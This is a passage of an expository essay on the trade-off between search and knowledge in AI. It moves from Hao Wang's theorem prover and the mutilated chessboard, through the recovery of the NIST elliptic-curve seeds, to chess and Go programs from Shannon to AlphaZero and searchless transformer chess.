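Hao Wang was right that these theorems do not require heuristics in the 1957 sense of methods without a guarantee. The 1958 paper had presented exhaustive search as the only fully specified alternative to the Logic Theorist, although Gentzen's work was already more than twenty years old. *Hao Wang on the formalisation of mathematics* (Paulson, 2023) calls him the creator of "the first truly powerful automatic theorem prover".

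His criticism is weaker against two other claims. Newell, Shaw and Simon also offered their program as a theory of how people solve problems, and a faster program that works differently does not refute such a theory. The third premise of the classical argument, that reliably solving hard problems takes information, also survives, because Hao Wang's program did use information about where proofs lie. Logicians had discovered that information decades earlier, and he built it into the program's rules. Those rules are even a heuristic in Minsky's broader sense.

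The method also has limits. Rules that produce two lines can keep doubling the work, so some formulas take exponentially long, though none in *Principia* does. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every case in a logic that includes "for every" and "there is". Hao Wang found that the theorems in *Principia* that use these terms all belong to a class that a program can decide, and his third program proved about 85 per cent of them in an hour. But he accepted that partial strategies might be useful where no efficient general method exists. According to Newell and Simon, this happened in theorem proving, where researchers resisted heuristics that might miss proofs until their programs had repeatedly failed because of combinatorial explosion.

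Hao Wang's second program generated formulas and looked for interesting theorems among them. It tested about 14,000 formulas an hour and kept about 1,000, which disappointed Wang because too many were trivial. He could quickly test whether a formula was a theorem but had only a crude test for whether it was interesting.

### The mutilated chessboard

A domino covers two neighbouring squares of a chessboard, so 32 dominoes can cover the whole board. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

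Counting colours shows that 31 dominoes cannot cover the mutilated board, without trying every arrangement. The two missing corners are opposite and so have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. For comparison, the intact board has 12,988,816 complete coverings, and a search would also run into a huge number of partial ones.

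The same argument works on a smaller board, here with + and − as the colours:

```
 .  -  +  -
 -  +  -  +
 +  -  +  -
 -  +  -  .
```

This board has six pluses and eight minuses, and seven dominoes would need seven of each.

Only the crudest search has to try all the arrangements, which Newell and Simon joked would take "(literally) heavenly patience". A program can work down the board row by row and store only which squares of the next row the dominoes already cover. With eight columns there are at most 2⁸, or 256, such patterns, so the program finishes almost at once. But the number of patterns doubles with every extra column, so this method is hopeless on a 100 by 100 board. The colouring argument is equally short for a board of any size.

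In 1964 John McCarthy proposed the problem as a "tough nut" for automatic theorem provers, and mathematicians later proved that it is hard for them. We can encode it with a yes-or-no variable for each of the 108 places where a domino could lie, and clauses stating that some domino covers each square and that no two overlap. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". To prove that no covering exists, a program applies this rule until it derives a contradiction.

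Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that for a 2*n* by 2*n* board, every resolution proof has at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant *c* greater than 0. Michael Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker exponential bound. When a conventional CDCL solver shows that a formula has no solution, its work amounts to a resolution proof. So no such solver can deal with large mutilated boards in this form, however well it chooses its guesses. A heuristic can help a program find a short proof only if one exists, and none exists here in the language the program uses to reason.

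Short proofs are also possible without colouring. In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere published some in a stronger proof system, which allows steps "without loss of generality". If two horizontal dominoes fill a 2-by-2 block, two vertical ones can replace them, so a proof need not consider both cases. The length of these proofs grows only polynomially with the size of the board.

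Newell and Simon said they would give high marks for intelligence to a system that found the colouring argument. They also used the puzzle to illustrate their suggestion that changing the description may just replace the search for a solution with a search for a description.

Even if finding a better description takes a second search, that search can be much smaller. Suppose a program tries to number the squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, so that every domino covers a total of zero. Neighbouring squares must then have opposite numbers. Once the program writes +1 on one square, all the others follow, with +1 on every square of that colour and −1 on every square of the other. If dominoes could cover the board, its total would be zero, but it is 2 or −2. Once the program has decided to look for a quantity that every domino leaves unchanged, it needs no branching search.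 The hard part is thinking to look for one, and mathematicians usually do because similar tricks have worked on other problems.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A case from October 2026 involved a similar change of description. Websites and software publishers prove that their messages are genuine using ECDSA, a digital signature standard that relies on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of these curves, each with a 20-byte "seed" from which anyone can calculate one of the numbers in the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a secret weakness.

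Jerry Solinas, who produced the seeds at the NSA, remembered making them by scrambling a joke phrase with a hash function, but he had forgotten the exact phrase and the details of the procedure. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one of his suggestions for the wording, "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences, and differences in punctuation or hashing add more possibilities. People who tried likely phrases found nothing.

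*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase, and the model solved it in under half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the steps. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the kind supplied with programming languages in the 1990s. It found that in some seeds the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times. One common generator always produces this pattern when a program uses its output in a certain way.

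This generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps part of the result. The calculation is reversible, so Claude could work back through earlier states from a seed to the value that had started the generator. For all ten seeds of one main type, five of them NIST's, that value was a clock time between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. He had organised a reward for the answer three years earlier, and he wrote his own program to reproduce the seeds. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and takes the 1,842nd group of 20 bytes.

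The new description makes the space much smaller. A seed has 160 bits, so there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds, but 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds. Even without running the generator backwards, a program could start it at each of those seconds and produce 7,026 groups of bytes, enough to reach the latest one that NIST published. This would take about 9 × 10¹² steps, or a few hours on an ordinary processor. The chance that any of the results would match a given seed by accident is about 3 in 10³⁷, so there would be no real doubt that a match was more than a coincidence.

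The same figures bear on the suspicion of a backdoor. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable results, it would have had "barely 30 bits of freedom", or about a billion options. One proposed way of planting a weakness would have needed 70 bits. However, he could not explain why the NSA's program skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked.

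Someone still had to think of the generator. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, remarks that coming up with possibilities to test is "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction". This is Newell and Simon's point about moving the search to another space. But that space was small for anyone familiar with the programming of the 1990s, because few generators were in common use and programmers usually started them from the clock. The people who tried phrases also had information, from the man who had made the seeds. It was wrong, so they were searching a space that did not contain the answer, and more computing would not have helped.

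### What chess masters recognise

A single observation about colours settles the chessboard puzzle because the puzzle is regular. Newell and Simon suggested that when a problem has an irregular structure and no simple mathematical description, intelligent behaviour may depend mainly on knowing many relevant patterns. Their main evidence came from chess players.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked grandmasters and weaker players to think aloud while choosing a move, and published the results in 1946. The grandmasters chose better moves, but de Groot found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. He also showed players a position for 2 to 15 seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. The strongest players placed over 90 per cent of the pieces correctly, and ordinary club players about half.

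William Chase and Simon repeated the memory test in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters put the pieces on the board at random, the master did no better than the others. A better general memory therefore could not explain the master's results.

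Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They timed players rebuilding positions and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks. The master's chunks contained more pieces than the beginner's.

The estimate of 50,000 patterns came from a computer simulation. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that stored several hundred patterns and used them to reconstruct positions. They extrapolated from its scores to estimate that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000. Recognising one pattern among so many doesn't require checking them all, because sixteen yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer, are enough to distinguish 65,536 patterns.

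Later researchers disagreed about the number. Dennis Holding argued in 1985 that about 2,500 patterns might be enough if the same group counted only once, regardless of its colour or its place on the board. But experiments showed that moving familiar groups to other parts of the board makes them harder to remember, which suggests that players store the location too. Fernand Gobet and Simon later raised the estimate for a grandmaster to about 300,000. When they combined 13 studies, they also found that stronger players remember random positions slightly better, probably because a few familiar groups occur by chance.

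A more serious objection is that remembering a position is different from choosing a move. In a 1982 experiment by Holding and Robert Reynolds, stronger players remembered partly random positions no better than weaker players but still found better moves in them. Other studies found that stronger players search deeper, especially in complicated positions, contrary to what de Groot had reported.

Evidence from fast play supports the view that chess masters rely on recognition. Gobet and Simon looked at exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating of about 2,650, still grandmaster level, compared with his usual 2,750. This shows that a player can keep most of their skill after losing most of their time to calculate. It does not show that masters hardly search, since even a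 few seconds allow some looking ahead, and recognition may tell a player which lines are worth following.

### The knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum drew a more general conclusion from programs that solve scientific problems. He and Lenat stated it in 1987 as the knowledge principle: a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". On this view, general problem-solving methods leave too much to search.

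Their best example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began in 1965. Dendral used a molecule's chemical formula and some measurements to work out how its atoms are connected. The table shows how many structures the program still had to consider for one typical formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, as the researchers added each kind of knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
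| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each kind of atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for the weights of the molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

The bond rules, the fragment weights and the basic principles together reduce the number about fortyfold. The NMR rules then reduce it more than a millionfold. NMR measures how atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field, which reveals what their neighbours are. Most of the reduction therefore required an additional measurement as well as rules for interpreting it.

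Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that 43 million processors could also speed up a blind search 43 million times, perhaps by 1995. Asking chemists how they solved the problem was already possible in 1965. Lenat and Feigenbaum added that the order of the search no longer matters when only one candidate is left.

Many expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, followed the same plan. Mycin, a medical program, and R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1981, had simple control methods that applied their rules exhaustively, but in search spaces that knowledge had already made small. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were often enough for competent performance on a narrow task.

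Expert systems failed abruptly outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases concluding that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. They thought the remedy was more knowledge, including millions of everyday facts that nobody bothers to write down. Lenat had already begun the Cyc project to enter such facts by hand. Over four decades it collected tens of millions of facts and rules but never achieved a general understanding of language. Language models later acquired much of this everyday knowledge by training on text, which supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's belief that broad knowledge matters, but not their method of entering it by hand.

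Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that people often regard specific knowledge as "compiled search", the stored results of earlier trial and error. They noted that we all know something about electricity, though few of us have flown a kite in a thunderstorm.

### Preparation and deliberation

Newell described this exchange in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) as a trade-off between preparation (what a system has stored before a problem arrives) and deliberation (the computing it does afterwards). He drew on work by the chess programmers Hans Berliner and Carl Ebeling to plot systems on a graph with preparation on one axis and deliberation on the other. Curves connected the combinations that give equally good performance. Human chess masters were far along the preparation axis, while the chess machines of the 1980s were far along the deliberation axis.

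People have little choice about where they are on this graph. A person cannot learn to examine thousands of positions a second but can go on learning patterns for decades. The designer of a program can choose, as Korf did when he computed tables for Rubik's Cube before the search began. The Logic Theorist's ten-second proof of theorem 2.12 also relied on theorems the program had already proved.

How much preparation is worthwhile depends on how often the system will use it. If preparing takes time *P* and each problem then takes time *D*, solving *N* problems takes

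$$T = P + N D$$

A large *P* makes sense if it reduces *D* and *N* is large.

Stored knowledge can also increase *D*, because a program has to find the relevant item each time. In the late 1980s Steven Minton studied a planning program that learned rules from its own successes. Some of these rules took more time to check than they saved, so a program that kept them all could become slower as it learned. Minton had the program estimate how much time each rule took and saved, and discard the rules that did not save time overall.

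## Chess and Go: how much search, and how well aimed

A chess program has limited time for each move. It can spend all of that time looking further ahead, or spend some of it deciding which moves are worth looking at. Chess and Go are good games for comparing the two approaches, because programs can play each other thousands of times and the winner is clear under the rules.

### Shannon's two types of program

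Shannon described both approaches in 1950. A type A program examines every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth, applies an evaluation function to the resulting positions and works back by minimax. A type B program examines only selected moves and follows each line until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

Shannon's example evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total. A count like this is meaningless in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen with its own, White is nine points ahead only until Black recaptures.

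Shannon expected a type A program to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, so a machine that evaluated a million positions per second, which he considered very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes for each move. The program would also stop after exactly three moves, even halfway through an exchange. By comparison, a chess master in one of de Groot's experiments examined only 44 positions, along 16 lines of play.

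Type B addresses each weakness with a separate function. One checks whether a position is stable, and the program keeps searching the line while it is not, for example while a piece is under attack from a less valuable one. The other rates whether each move is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks get high ratings, and moves further down the line need a higher rating to be explored. Shannon warned that this screening should not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as offering a piece that the opponent cannot safely take. He preferred type B because "a little selection goes a long way" when the possibilities multiply by about a thousand with every move and reply.

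Most early programmers agreed. Turing's program, which he worked through by hand, followed only lines that involved captures, and it lost to a weak player, according to UC Irvine's *A brief history of computer game programs* (1997). Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* lists how many moves some later programs considered at each level. The program that Alan Kotok wrote at MIT with McCarthy's help considered 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 moves at its eight levels, which gives 48 lines of play. Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack considered more, with 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7 moves at the first five levels. This gives 127,575 lines, compared with about 24 million for a program that looks at all 30 legal moves at each of those levels.

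Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program NSS, described in 1958, selected moves by their purpose. It had a list of goals, such as keeping the balance of material, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had its own generator, which proposed only moves that served it. The program then analysed each proposed move until the position was quiet with respect to every goal. One version played the first acceptable move it found instead of looking for the best. NSS played poorly, but Simon and Newell predicted at about the same time that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

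### The return to looking at every move

The dominant program of the early 1970s, called Chess, came from Northwestern University. Up to version 3.6 it was a type B program. It used a simple evaluation function to pick the most promising moves in each position and ignored the rest. Its main programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, were deeply dissatisfied with this method. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they rewrote the program in 1973 to consider every legal move, an approach they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

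Chess 4.0 won that year's North American championship within months of the rewrite. It lost to a selective program, Chaos, at the first world championship in 1974, but a later version won the second in 1977. By then, other programmers were switching to type A too.

Chess programs moved from selective search to considering every move partly because the selective programs often discarded the best move and could not recover from the mistake. Alpha-beta pruning had also greatly reduced the computation needed to consider every move. Slate and Atkin's program also kept a table of positions it had already evaluated.

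Most of the new programs adopted Shannon's first remedy and followed captures beyond the fixed depth until the position was quiet, so they were not type A in his strict sense. But they stopped discarding moves on a first impression. Cray Blitz, which became world champion in 1983, made the same change. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey by Tony Marsland, the program had originally rejected some moves in every position, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk.

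### What another level of search is worth

Once programs considered every move, their designers could measure how much searching deeper improved play. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict their results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran experiments with Belle, a chess machine he had built with Joe Condon. In one of them, a version of Belle that searched four levels deep beat a version that searched three by 16 points to 4. Thompson then had versions searching four to nine levels play 20 games against each of the others, and calculated these ratings:

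| Levels searched | Rating | Gain from the last level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,235 | |
| 5 | 1,570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1,826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2,031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2,208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2,328 | 120 |

The computer scientist Monroe Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. With alpha-beta and good move ordering, each extra level takes about √30, or 5.5, times as much work, which is about two and a half doublings. An extra level should therefore be worth about 250 points, which is near the middle of Thompson's range.

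The gains shrink as the search gets deeper, although 20 games are too few to measure each gap precisely. Heinz (2000) used 17,150 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6 that searched between 5 and 12 levels. The deeper version kept winning its matches, but at greater depths it won fewer games and drew more.

Experiments of this kind may exaggerate the value of depth. Two copies of a program share the same evaluation function, so the deeper one tends to find what the other has overlooked. Against a different opponent, it may lose because of something the shared function leaves out. But Belle also beat other programs, winning the 1980 world championship in a playoff. Marsland's survey describes this win as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

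### Deep Blue

Before Deep Blue, the same team built Deep Thought 2, a fast machine with less chess knowledge. It examined 3 to 5 million positions per second and played at a rating of nearly 2,600, about 200 points below Kasparov. The team concluded from this machine that they had to build long-range chess knowledge into the hardware explicitly, because search would not supply it, and that a machine searching more deeply should also search more selectively.

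Deep Blue's 1997 version had 480 special-purpose chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of each as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The whole machine examined up to about 200 million positions per second. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, calls speed "secondary" and says that the team avoided a faster design because it was too risky in the time left before the match.

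The evaluation function used about 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 in the version that had lost to Kasparov the year before. Some features concerned material, and others concerned things like the safety of the king or a rook on a file that might open later. The team adjusted the features' weights partly by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and partly with automatic methods.

Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. If one move was clearly better than every alternative, the machine looked deeper after it, since the opponent's play would then depend on that single move. It did the same for other forcing sequences. In three minutes it typically searched about 12 levels deep, and it followed forcing lines well beyond that. It won the May 1997 match with two wins, one loss and three draws.

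Whether this refutes Newell and Simon's doubt about brute-force chess depends on what brute force means. If it means considering every move and pruning only when it is safe, they were soon wrong. Programs of that kind already dominated computer chess when their lecture appeared in 1976, and one of them, Belle, reached master level in 1983.

If it means examining every position down to a fixed depth, their doubt was justified. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes. With 30 legal moves in each position, an unpruned search of that size covers only seven levels. Belle was rated about 2,000 when searching seven levels, which is good for a club player but about 800 points below Kasparov. Deep Blue's better evaluation function would have closed some of that gap, but surely not all. A full tree of 12 levels has about 5 × 10¹⁷ endpoints, and Deep Blue examined fewer than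 one position for every ten million of them.

Later programs showed how much more a better-aimed search could achieve. In 2009 a mobile phone running Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2,898, higher than any human has held, though ten games give only a rough estimate.

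### AlphaGo's two networks

Programs using these methods stayed weak at Go for much longer than at chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search needs almost 16 times as much work for each further level. Evaluating positions was an even bigger problem, because a stone's value depends on its relation to others all over the board, and nobody had found a simple formula for this.

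Google DeepMind's AlphaGo addressed both problems with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two main ones. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, which reduces the breadth of the search. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which reduces its depth.

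DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an internet server. It predicted the player's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

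The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same eventual winner, so a network trained on whole games memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game the policy played against itself. Training on these positions gave an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions.

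AlphaGo used the networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends most of its effort on moves that have done well so far. Earlier Go programs judged a position by quickly playing it out to the end many times and counting the wins. AlphaGo averaged the result of one such playout with the value network's estimate. The version that combined them won at least 95 per cent of games against versions that used only one of the two.

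Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo played better when its search was guided by the network that imitated people than by the stronger network trained on wins. This is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins had concentrated the stronger network on a single best move. The search can still find the best move if the network ranks it third, but it will rarely find a move to which the network gives almost no probability.

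In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. During the match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

### Choosing which branch to follow

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games and no fast playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a position and produces both a policy and a value. To choose a move, the program repeats the following steps, 1,600 times per move during training:

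1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising branch at each point until reaching a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network on that position to get its value and a probability for each of its moves.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to the visit count of every move on it and updating each move's average value.

When the search is over, the program favours the moves it has visited most. The rule for following branches in step 1 is to take the move *a* in position *s* that has the largest value of

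$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value, for the player making the move, of the positions the search has reached through it. *P* is the probability the policy gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position. The constant *c* sets the weight given to exploration. Sheppard (2018), in *PUCT formula*, points out that the second term differs from the usual one in Monte Carlo tree search, which has a logarithm and puts the whole fraction under the square root.

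Suppose that the search has made 100 visits to a position with three moves, that *c* is 1, and that *Q* is an estimated chance of winning:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Move C has the worst average, but the program tries it next because it has visited it so little. If every further visit to C also gives 0.40, C's total falls below B's after three more visits, and the program switches to B. A promising result for C would instead lead to more visits. The rule never completely excludes a move unless its probability is zero, so it avoids the irreversible mistakes of the early selective programs.

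The search also provides the training data. AlphaGo Zero starts with random network weights and plays against itself. The network learns to predict the eventual winner and the proportion of the search's visits that went to each move. The search usually chooses better moves than the network's policy alone, so imitating the search improves the policy, which in turn improves later searches.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and measured its strength with and without search. The network alone, always playing the move it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone should beat the version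 with search about once in 200,000 games. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the estimate depends on results against players of intermediate strength.

### Fewer positions, but more work on each

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

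The next table compares these speeds with earlier ones. The figures for Kasparov and Deep Blue come from Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), and those for Chess 4.5 come from UC Irvine. The last column assumes three minutes per move for the first three players and one minute, the limit in AlphaZero's match, for the others.

| Player | Positions per second | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | about 2 | about 360 |
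| Chess 4.5 (1976) | 270 to 600 | 50,000 to 110,000 |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million | 36 billion |
| Stockfish (2017) | 70 million | 4.2 billion |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | 4.8 million |

AlphaZero examined 875 times fewer positions than Stockfish and 7,500 times fewer per move than Deep Blue. Stockfish's supporters called the match unfair because Stockfish had little memory for storing results and a fixed minute per move, which prevented it from saving time for difficult positions. DeepMind answered most of these complaints in 2018 with a match of 1,000 games under normal time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

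Counting positions is also misleading because it ignores how much arithmetic each evaluation takes. A network of the size AlphaZero used needs about 1.5 billion multiplications to evaluate one chess position, so evaluating 80,000 positions per second takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications per second. Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads, which together could perform less than a hundredth as many operations per second. AlphaZero therefore did much more arithmetic than Stockfish, although it searched far fewer positions. It won because it used its computing to judge positions well, which was made possible by specialised chips that had not existed in Deep Blue's time.

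Conventional programs soon adopted the same idea on a smaller scale. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. It slowed the search but evaluated positions much better, and Stockfish has won most of the leading computer championships since. Stockfish also searches some moves much more deeply than others, so today's programs combine features of both of Shannon's types.

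### Chess without explicit search

If a network judges positions well enough, it may not need to search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the chance of winning that Stockfish would report after a given move in a given position. The network has 270 million adjustable numbers. To play, the program makes this prediction for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

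To produce the training data, Stockfish evaluated about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. It spent a twentieth of a second on each move, which adds up to about 24 years of searching on one processor. The network can play without search because Stockfish did the searching beforehand. In Newell's terms, the researchers moved the work from deliberation to preparation.

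In fast online games, the program reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs on the same site. The two groups of opponents are not strictly comparable, and people often resign lost positions where a program would play on. Stockfish was also clearly stronger than the network that learned from it, even when limited to the short time it had used to label each move.

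Some of the network's mistakes came from its design. Its input is only the current position, so it cannot tell when a repetition is about to produce a draw. When it is far ahead, many moves have a predicted chance of winning near 100 per cent, and the program may keep choosing among them without ever delivering checkmate. For the online games, the researchers let Stockfish help choose the move when the top five all scored above 99 per cent.

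A network that does not search explicitly may still look ahead to future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested for this in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design (Lc0, *Alphazero Primer*). The network processes a position in a fixed series of layers and keeps a set of internal numbers for each square of the board.

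Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which the right first move works only because of a later move by the same player. They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this worsened its choice of move. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, although that move was still two turns away. They also trained a simple program to predict the second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92 per cent of the time.

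The first experiment is more informative, since a network might represent a future move without using it. But the puzzles were ones that this strong network solved and a weaker one did not, and each had a clear main line. The experiments do not show how the network handles an ordinary position with many reasonable continuations, or that it builds and compares branches as a tree search does.

Two studies from 2025 extended this work. Diogo Cruz found that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, though the distance varied greatly between positions. He also found that it can represent more than one line of play. Elias Sandmann and colleagues examined which move the network would have chosen after each of its layers. Its playing strength rose steadily from layer to layer, but its ranking of the moves kept changing until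 the late layers. Sometimes the solution to a puzzle was the top choice in a middle layer and was then replaced by another move. So the network does more than retrieve a stored answer, but it can revise its choice only within a fixed number of layers.

Language models learn chess mostly from written games and commentary. In 2023, Mathieu Acher estimated the rating of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct at about 1,750 when it continued games written in standard notation, but it made an illegal move in about a sixth of its games. Some of OpenAI's later chat models played worse. In August 2025, eight general-purpose models competed in a tournament run by Google-owned Kaggle. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final, and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated their ratings at roughly 1,200 and 800 respectively. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 models led Kaggle's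 chess ratings. General-purpose models have since improved so quickly that these early results are a poor guide to how well the best ones play now.

Specialised training makes a large difference. John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games. They reported in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) that it reached grandmaster level in chess when it searched. In one version, a separate program ran a Monte Carlo tree search and used the model to suggest moves and evaluate positions. In another, the model wrote out a search tree as text before choosing its move. Both versions played better than the same model without search, and they examined far fewer positions than a conventional chess program does.

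### The exchange rate between training and search

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, almost the same as the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors. More or better training had replaced nearly all of that search. Andy Jones measured this trade-off between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board made of hexagons, because small boards allowed him to train many AlphaZero-style programs with little computation.

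Jones varied the size of the network, the length of training and the amount of search in play. He found that for a given playing strength, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much in play. In symbols, the computation *D* needed for play falls with the computation *P* spent on training roughly as

$$D \propto P^{-1.2}$$

The relation ends when the program evaluates only one position for each move, because its search cannot be reduced further.

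With this relation, the total compute for training a program to a given strength and then playing *N* games, *P* + *ND*, is lowest at *P* = 1.2*ND*, when training uses slightly more compute than all the search the program will ever do. Ten times as many games would justify only about 2.8 times as much training, because the better network needs less search in each game.

The rate at which search can substitute for training is specific to Hex on boards of up to nine by nine, and to one family of programs. In chess and Go, some positions depend on a long exact sequence that a network may misjudge however much it has trained. AlphaGo Zero learned to read "ladders", sequences of captures that can run right across the board, late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. Following a ladder takes many steps but almost no judgement, so search is well suited to it.

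### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that, over the long run, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He named search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. In his first example, chess, researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov. Sutton thought that people working on Go had wasted great effort trying to avoid search.

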